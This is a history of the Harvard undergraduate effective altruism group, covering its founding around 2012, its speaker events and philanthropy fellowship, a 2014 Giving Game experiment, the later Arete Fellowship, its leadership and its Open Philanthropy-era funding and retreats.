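# Harvard College Effective Altruism: the history of an undergraduate group

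## Founding and the first public programme, 2012 to 2015

Harvard College Effective Altruism (HCEA) is the effective altruism group for undergraduates at Harvard University. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then try to act on them. HCEA's organizers teach these ideas to other students through talks, dinners and a discussion course. The course now runs for seven weeks every semester, according to Harvard Effective Altruism's *There are lots of ways to join…*. The group started as Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy. In the 2013–14 academic year it became Harvard Effective Altruism, or Harvard College Effective Altruism (organizers used both names), and it is now Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism.

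### The ideas

Ben Kuhn, who ran the group from 2012, first heard the movement's best-known argument in high school, when the philosopher Peter Singer came to speak. He retold it in *How Philosophy Made My Life Awesome*, an October 2013 column for the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*. Someone walking to work in a new $500 suit passes a child drowning in a pond. Nearly everyone agrees that the walker should jump in, even though it would ruin the suit. Singer told the students that a $500 donation can save a child's life in Africa, and that it is hard to see why distance should make that child matter less. He concluded that people should give away a significant part of their income. Kuhn found the argument interesting but then ignored it for two years.

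The argument only works if some charity saves lives at roughly the price claimed. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky left jobs in finance and founded GiveWell in 2007 to look for such charities, and it publishes a short list of the best it finds. Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord started in 2009, encourages people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. 80,000 Hours, which started in 2011, gives career advice and is named after the number of hours in a typical working life. One of its early ideas was earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. In Harvard Political Review's *The New Social Movement of our Generation* (2015), an HCEA organizer explained that a graduate who goes into finance instead of working for Oxfam might pay for three Oxfam employees out of the difference in salary. Kuhn's own examples were Jeff Kaufman,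 a programmer at Google, and Julia Wise, a social worker, who lived nearby. In 2012 they lived on $11,000 and gave away $50,000.

Effective altruists also compare whole problems, which they call cause areas. The organizer's article lists three that the movement puts first: global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk, meaning dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics or unfriendly artificial intelligence that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. To choose among cause areas, effective altruists ask how big each problem is, how much good extra effort would do, and how many people already work on it. Scott and Wall-Feng reported in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (*Crimson*, 2023) that students in the group's later course learned these tests as importance, tractability and neglectedness. The students also learned to ask about counterfactual impact, the difference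 between what happens if you act and what happens if you don't, which is very small if you volunteer at a soup kitchen that already has plenty of volunteers.

### Who started it

Effective altruism was barely established when the group began. Kaufman judged in *When Did EA Start?* that the movement did not exist at the beginning of 2008 but did by 2012. The term dates from late 2011.

It is unclear who founded the group. In a July 2014 interview with Pablo, Kuhn said he had started going to local meetups for readers of Less Wrong, a website about reasoning well, in the spring of his first year at Harvard. That was 2012, since he was in the class of 2015. At the meetups he met Kaufman and Wise, who put him in touch with "the folks who were then running" Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy. Almost everyone else then left, and Kuhn became president.

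The organizer's article also gives 2012 as the founding year and describes the first activities as occasional meet-ups to discuss ideas. That fits Kuhn's account, but 2012 may be the year he took over rather than the year someone else started the group. The author was writing three years later and made at least one error about the movement's history, calling Ord a co-founder of GiveWell. Neither Kuhn nor the article names the earlier organizers. Kuhn has also written that he "started" the group, which is an exaggeration, though he inherited little more than its name.

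The change of name is easier to date, because the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law research programme at Harvard Law School, posted the group's notices on its website. Petrie-Flom Center's *HHIP* (2013), the notice for a talk by Singer on 8 November 2013, still uses the old name. Petrie-Flom Center's *Harvard Effective Altruism (HEA)*, the notice for a talk by the physicist Max Tegmark on 4 March 2014 about the long-run future of life, uses the new one. The organizers introduced Tegmark's subject as an area they had not covered much before, and the word "philanthropy" in the old name would not have described it well.

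### From one member to a board of ten

Kuhn did not think he was a good leader and did not much enjoy leading, but he did it because he expected the work to do a lot of good. In his advice for students starting similar groups, he says that the group grew in two years from one member to a board of ten, with scores more students regularly attending talks. These figures are his own, and he warns that he only ever ran one group.

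Kuhn gives most of the credit to having a second president. Working alone, he would start organizing an event in a burst of excitement, hit a problem, decide the plan was doomed and let everything stop. Towards the end of Kuhn's first year in charge, John Sturm, who had joined as an ordinary member, began organizing events too. Sturm took on half the work, often more, and kept going when Kuhn was demoralized.

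Recruiting went badly at first. At Harvard's activities fair, Kuhn waited for people to glance at the poster, said a hesitant hello, and apologized for how cheesy it sounded to look for the best ways of improving the world. In three hours he recruited one person who came to more than one meeting. Kuhn decided afterwards that his visible embarrassment had put off more people than the idea itself. He later tried a different pitch in a dining hall, where he walked up to a student and held out a dollar bill, which the student would take without thinking. He then asked whether the student wanted to give the dollar to charity, offered short descriptions of three charities to choose from, and explained the group only when the student asked what was going on. Organizers called the exercise a Giving Game.

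Kuhn's verdict on the fair is not quite consistent. In *Thoughts on outreach*, a more sober review of the same period, he says that the fair booth found two of the group's most dedicated members, both of whom later sat on the board. He may have had two different years in mind. He is also less keen in the review on pressing people to join. Friends he had pressed came once and then made excuses, and several took an interest later, after he had stopped asking. Word of mouth did little, because each new recruit tended to be less enthusiastic than the person who had brought them in. Kuhn's best guess was that the methods that worked, such as a listing with The High Impact Network, an early organization for effective altruist groups, or an entry in the handbook for visiting high school seniors, had found people who were already half interested.

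### The speakers

Public talks were the group's most visible activity, and Kuhn recruited most of the speakers by emailing strangers. About 20 percent of the people he and Sturm emailed cold gave a talk. Kuhn used a program that returned unanswered messages to his inbox after a week so he could follow up, and he set targets for the number of good emails he sent because he found counting replies depressing. Kuhn says the Harvard name helped. Nir Eyal, a medical ethicist at Harvard Medical School, served as the faculty adviser that Harvard requires for student groups, and he also suggested speakers and made introductions. The organizers raised thousands of dollars for speakers' fees, and a supporter promised backup money in case Harvard's grants fell through.

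Toby Ord gave one of the earliest talks, on 26 March 2013. The Petrie-Flom Center's announcement, *Harvard HIP (High Impact Philanthropy): Toby Ord speaking tonight*, argues that critics of foreign aid had left out its greatest successes, such as the eradication of smallpox, and that these alone justified everything ever spent on aid. The following autumn was much busier. Larry Temkin, a philosopher at Rutgers, opened it in September with a lecture on global poverty, which the organizers advertised with a poster of his face enlarged to twenty times its usual size.

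In October the organizers hosted a critic of effective altruism, the Yale philosopher Thomas Pogge. He asked whether reforming institutions might do as much good as effective altruism or more, as the notice in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Wednesday @ 8pm* put it, and whether effectiveness was the only standard to use. His sharpest point, according to the notes in Kuhn (2013), *Effective Altruism or Mobilization for Institutional Reform?*, was that the drowning-child story makes the people who hear it look better than they are. The passer-by did nothing to put the child in the pond, but people in rich countries, Pogge argued, take part in a global system that causes poverty, so they owe the poor something stronger than rescue.

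The programme also covered existential risk that same autumn. Jaan Tallinn, who helped start Skype, told undergraduates how he had come to worry about it and urged technology developers to build in safety margins and keep questioning their assumptions. Eyal (2013) reported in *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn highlights X-risk* that the talk received long applause.

Singer's visit on 8 November drew the largest crowd, overflowing a room with 350 seats. He had already spoken at the law school at midday about the treatment of animals, a talk Schacter (2013) covered for the *Crimson* in *Peter Singer Advocates for Animal Rights*. Kuhn thought that most people in these big audiences had no interest in the group's other activities, and that the group may have gained few members from the talks. He still thought famous speakers were worth the trouble, mainly because they made the group's smaller programme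 look serious.

### The philanthropy fellowship

The group's first public programme was the philanthropy fellowship, which Kuhn says really got membership going. In groups like this one, a fellowship is an unpaid course or series of meetings that students apply to join. The organizers announced the first one in September 2013, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Upcoming Event* (2013).

1. Before term the organizers secured their speakers, and an anonymous local donor promised to match whatever the fellows raised.
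2. At the first events of the year they told everyone about the fellowship, with Singer and Tallinn already on the list, and sent a short application form to a great many mailing lists.
3. They interviewed the applicants who seemed a good fit, one at a time, mostly to get to know them and to explain what the fellowship would ask of them.
4. Fellows came to the talks, which were open to anybody, and to dinners with the speakers, which were not.
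5. At the end of term the fellows did a project together. In autumn 2013 they raised money for GiveWell's three top charities.

The fellowship was less selective than it appeared. Kuhn thinks the organizers accepted everyone they interviewed, and says they used the form mainly to keep out people who wanted to promote their own charities. He speculates that the fellowship worked because students wanted dinner with Peter Singer, valued something they had to apply for, and kept a commitment they had made in September, before coursework began. The last explanation fits poorly with his own review, which reports that attendance at weekly meetings fell substantially in both of the first two semesters. The organizers also lost touch with many of the autumn fellows after the fellowship ended, because they had little else to offer them.

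The dinners sometimes took students outside their own circle. Sturm, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as John, said he had learned the most from one with Harvard College Faith and Action, a Christian student group. Many of the Christian students aimed to act as Jesus would, whatever the consequences, and felt that they should help their neighbours before, or at least alongside, people far away. When the effective altruists pressed them with thought experiments, most said reluctantly that saving one soul was better than saving any number of lives.

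### Testing the pitch

For their spring 2014 project, the fellows ran an experiment. They set up laptops by the exit of Annenberg, Harvard's first-year dining hall, and offered people on their way out a dollar to donate to one of three charities. The computer randomly chose which set of charities each person saw. Afterwards a member of Harvard Effective Altruism (HEA) asked why the person had chosen that charity, briefly described the group, and invited them to join its email list or that of The Life You Can Save, an organization that promotes giving to effective charities. The fellows counted sign-ups and published the results in *HEA's Spring 2014 research* (2014).

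| Set | Charities on offer | People | Joined the group's list | Joined The Life You Can Save's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Against Malaria Foundation, Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, GiveDirectly | 58 | 36 (62.1%) | 21 |
| Effectiveness | The same three, each with a line on cost-effectiveness | 59 | 28 (47.5%) | 16 |
| Speculative | Against Malaria Foundation, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 80,000 Hours | 62 | 26 (41.9%) | 13 |

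The control charities distribute mosquito nets, treat parasitic worms and hand out cash. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute works on existential risk from artificial intelligence. People who saw the speculative set were about two-thirds as likely as the control group to join the group's list (a relative risk of 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.96). If the choice of charities made no difference, a gap that large would occur about three times in a hundred. The line on cost-effectiveness also seemed to lower sign-ups, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The fellows also acknowledged a flaw in their design, which was that the descriptions with the extra line took longer to read.

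Few student clubs run randomized tests, but this one supports only a fairly modest conclusion. The fellows made four comparisons, and only one was statistically significant at the usual threshold. It would not remain significant after a standard correction for making four comparisons. The speculative set replaced two charities at once, so it is unclear whether students were put off by existential risk or by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice service and an unusual choice for a one-dollar donation. The person asking for the email address had also just heard which charity the student picked, and could have unintentionally changed the pitch. Giving an email address is also much less of a commitment than joining, and Kuhn himself says that few people from the Giving Games got further involved.

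The fellows said they would keep the result in mind for future Giving Games, but it did not affect the choice of speakers. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Existential Risk* lists the autumn 2014 talks, which began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligent machines and continued with the geneticist George Church on the dangers of biotechnology.

### The peak of 2015

Kuhn's successor, Ales Flidr, ran the group with Sturm that autumn. Flidr wrote that it was nearing a "critical mass of dedicated people" and helping to start groups at MIT and Tufts, and that its organizers volunteered for the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit working on existential risk. The third philanthropy fellowship took both graduate students and undergraduates, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Harvard Effective Altruism* (2014). By October the group had members at Harvard Business School and planned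 to become a university-wide organization, according to the center's *Inaugural SG Global Chat* (2014), which was addressed to public health students.

The fellowship had once accepted almost everyone who applied, but in spring 2015 it had 67 applicants for 24 places. Weeks before Singer returned to speak on 12 April, more than 1,500 people had replied online that they would attend, and the organizers booked a second lecture hall for the overflow. Eyal told the *Harvard Political Review* that this "basically never happens for academic events". Singer told the audience that David Geffen's recent gift of $100 million to a New York concert hall could have gone to preventing or curing blindness instead. Afterwards, people rushed the stage for autographs and selfies.

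The talk opened Harvard's first Effective Altruism Week, which HCEA ran until 17 April with the philosophy department as co-sponsor. The week included a careers panel on earning to give, a lecture by the economist Daron Acemoğlu on why some countries are so much poorer than others, a film about existential risk, and a contest to win career coaching from 80,000 Hours. A few days later, the moral philosopher Derek Parfit came to speak about giving.

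It is unclear how much of that crowd belonged to the group. Replying online takes little effort, and Singer had a new book out. A separate Singer event at a Cambridge theatre the next evening sold out too (Harvard Book Store, *Peter Singer*, 2015), without any help from HCEA. One student told Min that he had not heard of effective altruism before coming (*Philosopher Peter Singer Discusses Effective Altruism*).

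Hassenfeld, the co-founder of GiveWell, visited that December to speak about how and where to donate, the question the group had started with. The Harvard Crimson reported a small audience. Discussing GiveWell's top charities frankly, Hassenfeld called GiveDirectly the most outstanding organization it had found, but estimated that deworming did five to ten times as much good per dollar, and then criticized the management of one of the main deworming charities. The low turnout is weak evidence of decline, because the talk was near the end of term and Hassenfeld came to Harvard often, but it fits what Kuhn had suspected two years earlier, that most people who came to hear famous speakers did not stay involved. Sturm had come to think that a university group would arguably have most of its effect through the careers its members chose rather than through donations.

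## From giving to careers: the Arete Fellowship and changing leaders

Students in HCEA's philanthropy fellowship ended the program by raising money for charity. In 2018 the group's board relaunched it as the Arete Fellowship, a reading and discussion course. Its organizers care more about the work students do after graduating than about what they give away during term.

One reason for the change is that students have little money. Nikola Jurkovic, the group's president in spring 2023, told Scott and Wall-Feng that college students mostly can't donate a large share of their income or earn to give. But many students are still choosing a career. Daniela Shuman, who co-chaired the fellowship at the time, said HCEA mainly tries to get "high-potential individuals into careers" that address the problems effective altruists worry about.

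Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism, as the group is now called, dates this strategy to 2014. Its organizers describe a path that starts with introductory fellowships, talks and socials, continues with research and career planning, and produces graduates who are committed to effective altruist careers and have the skills for them. The date is plausible for the idea, since Sturm was already thinking this way, but the programme took longer to change, and even the 2015 careers panel was about earning to give.

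### Advice to organizers

Ales Flidr, who was finishing his time as HCEA's co-president in December 2015, later worked with James Aung, an organizer at Oxford, to write down what he had learned. They said their advice came from anecdotes rather than systematic data. They mainly advised organizers to spend their time on one-to-one conversations unless they had a good reason to do something else. They also used these conversations as a benchmark for other projects, so a project that took seven hours should do at least as much good as seven conversations.

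Huw Thomas, whose guide for the Oxford group drew on Aung's notes, said they valued talking in person because an organizer can explain an idea with more nuance and answer a newcomer's worries as they come up, which a lecturer facing 350 people can't do.

Flidr and Aung also told organizers not to teach, because good articles, talks and podcasts already existed and a student was unlikely to explain the ideas better. Organizers were instead to point each person to the right material, for example by sending three links after a meeting. Outreach was meant to be an offer that people were free to decline. Aung judged an event by whether it helped people in the audience tell if effective altruism might interest them. Many of Oxford's speaker events and a fundraising campaign failed this test.

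The advice started an argument among organizers elsewhere. One commenter pointed out that whether it was right depended on how many people could become interested. If a few people like effective altruism as soon as they hear of it and nobody else ever will, making an offer is enough. If many more would like it once someone presented it well, organizers who refuse to persuade will lose most of them. Kuhn's experience at Harvard is evidence for both views, since pressing his friends to join had failed, but so had his apologetic pitch at the activities fair.

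Organizers also disagreed about how big a group's committee should be. A defender of the Oxford approach criticized the group at Cambridge University, in England, for giving very many members formal roles. The defender argued that such a committee attracts people who will do menial tasks for the prestige of a title, and takes up time that the keenest members could spend learning. A former co-president of the Cambridge group replied that its committee of more than 40 people had allowed it to run about eight events a week. The former co-president guessed that a tenth or a fifth of the committee became deeply committed, but said its main value was getting things done.

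### A plan for a few people

Cullen O'Keefe took the advice further in *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19*. He was president of the university-wide group, which covered every Harvard school except the College, so his plan was not for HCEA. But he drew heavily on Flidr, and the people who commented on his drafts knew both groups.

O'Keefe argued that most of his group's value would come from what he called core EAs, people who give effective altruist considerations at least 80 percent of the weight when they choose a career path. He relied partly on a survey by 80,000 Hours, in which effective altruist organizations rated their shortage of money at only 1.3 out of 4 on average. They also said they would need $250,000 to give up their most recent junior hire for three years. O'Keefe concluded that a student group would almost always do more good by spending its time on changing careers than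 on raising donations. The survey is weak evidence for that, because the organizations were guessing at the value of people they had already picked, and those guesses are little guide to the value of the next student who comes to a meeting.

The plan followed the funnel model of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports effective altruism groups. In this model, many people enter at the top and a few come out at the bottom, and CEA thought it more important to get those few all the way through than to move everyone along one step. O'Keefe planned to start with introductory events for people who already wanted to do good or who studied subjects such as philosophy and computer science. One-to-one conversations came next, partly because turning up to one is a small sign of reliability. For the committed few, he wanted career planning and social events, so that they would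 feel at home and stay.

O'Keefe wanted less work on pledges to give. This was a change for him, as he had earlier led a group at Harvard Law School whose main event each year was a pledge of summer income, though he had already insisted in a post for that group that it was not only about money. He kept some pledge work in the new plan because he had come to effective altruism that way and did not want to damage relations with the organizations behind the pledges. He also adopted CEA's longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, but said the group should not push other causes aside.

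Holly Elmore, who had been involved in the Harvard groups, was torn about the plan but objected in a comment on his draft that it "seems to make EA into a secret society". She argued that spreading the ideas widely could raise their standing among influential people, lead more people to give, and attract future core members nobody would have thought to approach. She thought both groups had been strongest when they did a lot in public and supported their core organizers privately. Public projects gave organizers something more immediately altruistic to do than plan their own careers. She also asked whether the group was meant only to supply people to effective altruist organizations.

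O'Keefe largely agreed with her. He accepted that changing attitudes to philanthropy could matter a lot in the long run, and that hands-on work kept people's spirits up, but he still expected developing core members to be worth more. On the feeder question, he replied that core members did not have to follow 80,000 Hours' current list of recommended careers, and that organizers who knew someone well could give less orthodox advice. Neither had figures to settle it. HCEA's early history gives some support to each view. The crowds for Singer seem to have produced few members, but the board grew to ten during the same busy years of public events.

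### How the Arete Fellowship works

By spring 2018 HCEA's old fellowship lacked central organization and well-ordered materials. That summer the board appointed Stephen Casper fellowship chair. Casper archived what was left, wrote a new curriculum from scratch and renamed the course the Arete Fellowship, after a Greek word for excellence and virtue. Fellows met for nine weeks. Each week they did about an hour of reading, filled in a short online form and talked for an hour over dinner. They also wrote a blog post and took part in socials, one-to-one conversations and a Giving Game.

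Casper's course was close to Flidr and Aung's idea of pointing people to good material, although a fixed curriculum seems to go against their advice. Fellows got their explanations from the readings, and discussion leaders needed only a general knowledge of effective altruism and a willingness to learn the curriculum. One defender of Flidr and Aung's advice opposed introductory discussion groups altogether, arguing that lending someone a book often worked as well and took less of an organizer's time.

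The course is now shorter. Harvard College Effective Altruism described the autumn 2025 version as seven two-hour meetings on Monday evenings, with five to eight participants and one or two discussion leaders per section. Fellows spend about half of each meeting reading and the rest talking. Under Casper they read beforehand, so the change presumably helps with students who arrive unprepared. Anyone at any Harvard school can apply, and the organizers want people who are new to effective altruism or only lightly involved. Someone who gets in but can't make the meeting times can join in a later semester without reapplying.

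HCEA's organizers do not publish how they choose among applicants. The closest guide is the application form that Vanderbilt EA (2020) used for its own Arete course. Vanderbilt's organizers judged applicants on their essays alone, without seeing names, but sometimes broke ties by class year, diversity or signs of interest. They credited Harvard's group with founding the course and listed "concentration", Harvard's word for a major, among the things that shouldn't discourage anyone from applying, so they had probably adapted a Harvard form. That doesn't prove that Harvard's organizers selected people the same way.

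The fullest account of the early curriculum comes from Brown University, where Nick Whitaker and Emma Abele based a spring 2020 course on Casper's. Students began with the case for effective altruism and then learned its tools, including expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1 percent chance of saving a thousand people has the same expected value as saving ten for certain. Later sessions covered moral psychology, careers, human poverty, animals, economic progress and existential risk.

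Whitaker and Abele also set aside a session for objections. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to destroy the universe unless you hand over a dollar. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stakes are so large that a simple expected-value calculation may favor paying. Students also read a summary of the philosopher Susan Wolf's argument that someone who lived only by moral principles would miss much of what makes a life good, a fair point to raise in a course that asks people to choose a career on moral grounds. Whitaker wanted to strengthen the material on suffering because many students in Brown's earlier Arete course had asked what suffering and consciousness were.

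HCEA's spring 2023 syllabus covered global health in the second week, animal welfare in the fourth and longtermism in the fifth, as well as the risks of artificial intelligence. Scott and Wall-Feng sat in on a global health session with two leaders and, eventually, four fellows. It felt to them like a class section. Near the end, a leader asked which of GiveWell's top four charities each fellow would support. One chose the lowest-ranked, which pays caregivers in Nigeria to have babies vaccinated, arguing that vaccines were useful to poor people in more places than malaria treatment. Another wondered whether growing vegetables rich in vitamin A might be better than handing out supplements.

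Fellows who finished the course in that period received a $10 gift card to spend on a charity of their choice, and a second card if they gave $10 of their own. Giving had become a much smaller part of the programme than it had been in the philanthropy fellowship.

In 2023 HCEA had no central meetings, and graduates of the course stayed involved by joining one of its smaller groups, such as a reading group on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. Today graduates can apply to the Impact Research Initiative, an eight-week programme for Harvard and MIT students, which Harvard Effective Altruism advertises as a first step towards a research career. Small teams work with a mentor on a question in AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, global health or animal welfare, and the best project wins $1,500. The group also runs themed dinners, talks, retreats and trips to conferences.

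### How many stayed

Casper reported that 43 of the 45 fellows in 2018–19 finished the course and that about half were still involved in the club, some much more than others. He said participants' satisfaction was high but gave no scores. Many of the spring applicants had heard about the course from a friend who took it in the autumn, a clear improvement on Kuhn's time, when word of mouth did little. Shuman reported around 40 fellows in autumn 2022, nearly as many in one semester as Casper had in two.

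These results look very good beside an estimate by a Boston-area organizer, who wrote that only 2 to 10 percent of students who start an introductory course go on to engage with effective altruism. That range is for university groups in general, but at those rates, between one and five of Casper's 45 fellows would have done so. The two numbers may be compatible, because Casper counted any continuing involvement and was writing at the end of the year, when the spring fellows had only just finished. A count made two years later would probably have been lower.

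The organizers want to influence careers, which neither number measures. In one anecdote, a student who took the course in autumn 2022 told Scott and Wall-Feng that he loved poetry but planned to study computer science and linguistics, because he did not think poetry would do people good. But he had joined to challenge his own humanist views, so he may already have been moving that way. Measuring the course's effect would require comparing its graduates' jobs with those of similar students who never took it.

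### The course at other universities

The course spread faster than anything else HCEA had made. Casper put the materials online for free, with a guide and a handover document. By the end of the first year, groups at MIT, Duke, Stanford, Houston, North Carolina and Minerva had adopted the course, and at least seven more colleges in the United States and Canada planned to start that autumn.

Organizers at other universities adapted the fellowship. At Brown, Whitaker and Abele planned a semester-long version for academic credit, with ten guest speakers, a midterm paper analysing careers and a final project. Effective Altruism Duke (2021) invited applications for its fourth session that autumn and described the course as selective and available at "dozens of universities across the world". Columbia EA (2025) runs it for eight weeks in sections of three to five people, followed each week by a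 free dinner open to anyone. Columbia's organizers ask applicants to describe a conversation that changed their mind about something important and to list two questions that interest them, giving as one example whether shrimp deserve moral consideration.

Harvard's share of this influence is harder to determine. Yale already had its own effective altruism fellowship, whose organizers worked with Casper, and a reading group with dinner is easy to invent. Harvard's clearest contribution was a set of materials that a busy student could readily use.

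### Who led the group

The dates below show when each person is known to have held a post, and not necessarily when a term began or ended.

| When | Known leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Ben Kuhn, president | Pablo |
| 2013–14 | Kuhn and John Sturm, co-presidents | Pablo; Sturm |
| Autumn 2014 | Ales Flidr and Sturm, co-presidents | Flidr; John |
| April 2015 | Angie Jo, co-president | Min |
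| December 2015 | Flidr, outgoing co-president | The Harvard Crimson |
| 2016 to mid-2018 | Gap | |
| Mid-2018 to mid-2019 | Stephen Casper, fellowship chair; president unknown | Casper's own account |
| Mid-2019 to mid-2022 | Gap | |
| September 2022 | Marka Ellertson, president | Scott and Wall-Feng |
| Spring 2023 | Nikola Jurkovic, president; Daniela Shuman and Will Nickols, fellowship chairs | Scott and Wall-Feng |
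| Mid-2023 to 2026 | Gap | |

The gaps do not mean the group had stopped. In 2017, for example, Flidr and others interviewed the development economist Lant Pritchett for *The Turing Test*, a Harvard effective altruism podcast. On it, they tested how well guests understood the other side of a debate.

Undergraduates leave after four years, and none of HCEA's known presidents clearly served for more than about two. Kuhn, Flidr and Jurkovic were all running the group by their second year, and Ellertson was president in her last. A new president may have been a member for only a few semesters and may never have met the people who started the group's programmes.

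Much of what organizers learn therefore disappears when they graduate. Kuhn took over a group that almost everyone else had just left, and six years later Casper had to rebuild a fellowship that had run since the group's early days. Casper wrote a handover document to prevent a third such loss. It seems to have helped, since the course has outlasted several sets of organizers, although they have changed its length and format.

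Written materials can't replace people, though. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, a former Oxford organizer advised others to plan their succession early and then act on the plan. A later organizer of Stanford's effective altruism group credited its rapid growth after 2019 to a leader who had spent a lot of time talking to promising newcomers about taking on more of the work.

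Short terms also make it easy for a few people to change a group's direction. HCEA's board had ten members in 2014 but only four in 2023, so each person's interests had more influence. When one student complained that the group had neglected global health, another member replied that anyone who took the initiative would have support, and the student went on to run that work. The next organizers also come from the course. Shuman was helping to run it about a year after taking it, so the students it attracts one year may decide what HCEA does the next.

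## Grants, retreats and the separate AI safety team, 2021 to 2022

In Ben Kuhn's time, a private supporter was prepared to cover speakers' fees if Harvard's grants fell through. Scott and Wall-Feng reported that by 2022 HCEA got most of its money from large effective altruist organizations such as Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also funded individual students and other organizations around Harvard, and this money is easily mistaken for HCEA's.

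### Harvard's effective altruism groups

In early 2023 Jurkovic, HCEA's president, guessed that 20 to 50 undergraduates took part regularly, with dozens more in its introductory courses and hundreds on its mailing lists. In this period Trevor Levin, a former Harvard undergraduate, was a co-president of the university-wide group for Harvard's other schools. O'Keefe had once led that group.

Some of those schools also had groups of their own. HLS Effective Altruism is for law students and lists extreme poverty and existential risks from emerging technologies among the problems it cares about. The Effective Altruism Student Group at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government, meets weekly to discuss what effective altruism implies for policy and invites speakers who work in politics. Harvard Graduate School of Art & Sciences Effective Altruism is for graduate students in academic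 subjects.

The arts and sciences group had its own course, the Agathon Career Fellowship, whose name is Greek for "the good". Bakerlee, in *Apply for the Agathon Career Fellowship*, invited graduate students to four Monday evenings with free dinner, starting on 22 October. The year was probably 2018, when that date fell on a Monday. Stephen Casper launched the Arete Fellowship that same autumn. Agathon went straight to careers, which probably suited people who had already committed several years to one field. Students discussed what makes a dream job, which problems to work on and how to use their skills, and finished with coaching from each other and the organizers.

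The groups did much of their socializing together. Kennedy School members met other graduate groups from Harvard and the rest of Boston at socials. Jurkovic held HCEA's Saturday socials at the house he shared with four friends, and every second one was open to students from other universities. In 2022 HCEA's fellows and the university-wide group went on a retreat together.

### Who received the money

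Open Philanthropy publishes a short notice of each grant, often without a date, so most of the dates below come from Scott and Wall-Feng. The date for the office comes from the entry *Centre for Effective Altruism* in Longterm Wiki's online database of grants.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona Pollack, an undergraduate | $75,000 | Organizing effective altruism at Harvard | February 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
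| 116 University Organizer Fellows, three of them at Harvard | $3.1 million | Organizers' pay and group expenses | Autumn 2022 | Scott and Wall-Feng |
| CEA | $250,000 | One year's office for the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) | August 2022 | Open Philanthropy |

None of these grants went to HCEA in its own name. Jurkovic said only that the group sometimes got funding for club activities. Scott and Wall-Feng found that part of an Open Philanthropy grant had paid for the 2022 retreat, but did not say which grant.

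Pollack received her grant for effective altruism, but some of it went to AI safety. She helped found HAIST that spring, and by March 2023 she no longer organized for the effective altruism group. She told Scott and Wall-Feng that she had spent about $14,000 of the $75,000 on HAIST with the foundation's approval. Software subscriptions cost $7,200, and most of the rest paid for accommodation at a workshop in Arlington, Virginia, that HAIST held with MIT's AI safety group.

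The fellowship was a much larger programme. According to Open Philanthropy, a full-time undergraduate organizer in the United States could get $45,000 to $80,000 a year, and a part-time organizer could get a proportionate share. Groups could also get money for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. The 116 fellows received an average of about $27,000. Xander Davies, HAIST's other founder, was one of the three fellows at Harvard. He had given up other jobs to build the team and regarded the grant as an hourly wage. Open Philanthropy later reported giving fellows about $5.9 million between 2022 and 2024 and listed Harvard among their universities, but it did not break the total down by term or university, so the autumn 2022 figures come from Scott and Wall-Feng's article.

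Another Open Philanthropy grant may have reached Harvard indirectly. *Kuhan Jeyapragasan University Group Organizing* announced $250,000 for an organizer to travel between American universities, cover groups' expenses and pay students for their time. Jeyapragasan later helped run retreats for HAIST, but it is unclear whether any of this money went to HCEA. Open Philanthropy was also due to give CEA $8,875,000 for a centre in Harvard Square that never opened.

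### Why a foundation paid students

Two of the foundation's staff, Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, explained their reasoning when they announced the fellowship in August 2022. Open Philanthropy had surveyed people working on the projects it valued most and asked what had led them there. Local groups received 6 to 7 percent of the credit these people gave to sources connected with effective altruism. Student groups accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of that, or about 4 to 5 percent of the total. Student groups were cheap, though, and Bergal and Zabel said that some had been far more successful than others, even among the top universities.

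Zabel thought better pay might produce more strong groups. For example, she thought raising an organizer's wage from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a very strong group, rather than an average one, 5 percentage points more likely. For someone working, say, ten hours a week over a thirty-week academic year, the raise would cost $4,500. For that to be worthwhile, a very strong group must be worth at least $90,000 a year more than an average one. This estimate gives a rough sense of how highly the foundation valued recruits.

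Zabel also worried that the money would attract people who cared more about it than about the work, a serious problem when an organizer's achievements are hard to measure. But she had also heard of promising people who took other paths because the pay was low. She acknowledged that the spending might look frivolous, but preferred to explain unusual decisions rather than avoid them. Bergal added that they could be funding too many organizers or too few. By then they had offered money to 47 of the 78 organizers they had assessed.

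### The argument for retreats

In *University Groups Should Do More Retreats*, Levin, writing as tlevin (2022), argued that student groups were neglecting retreats, which should be a top priority and maybe the top one. At conferences he kept meeting people who had broadly agreed with effective altruism for some time but carried on with their previous plans until they went on a retreat and decided they should change their lives.

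Levin's explanation was that introductory courses and talks feel like classrooms, where students are used to discussing an idea without acting on it. He also thought that ambitious students choose careers partly to express who they are, so a new argument isn't enough if acting on it would mean giving up an identity. He had thought of himself as a public policy generalist, and needed to feel safe letting go of that before he could ask what would do the most good. A retreat gives people time to think, long private conversations, and new friends who have already made a similar change.

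Levin therefore advised that newcomers make up less than half of the group, because they need to meet people who take the ideas seriously. He advised that everyone stay at least one night and preferably two, early in the semester before coursework builds up. He also recommended natural surroundings, especially with a visible horizon.

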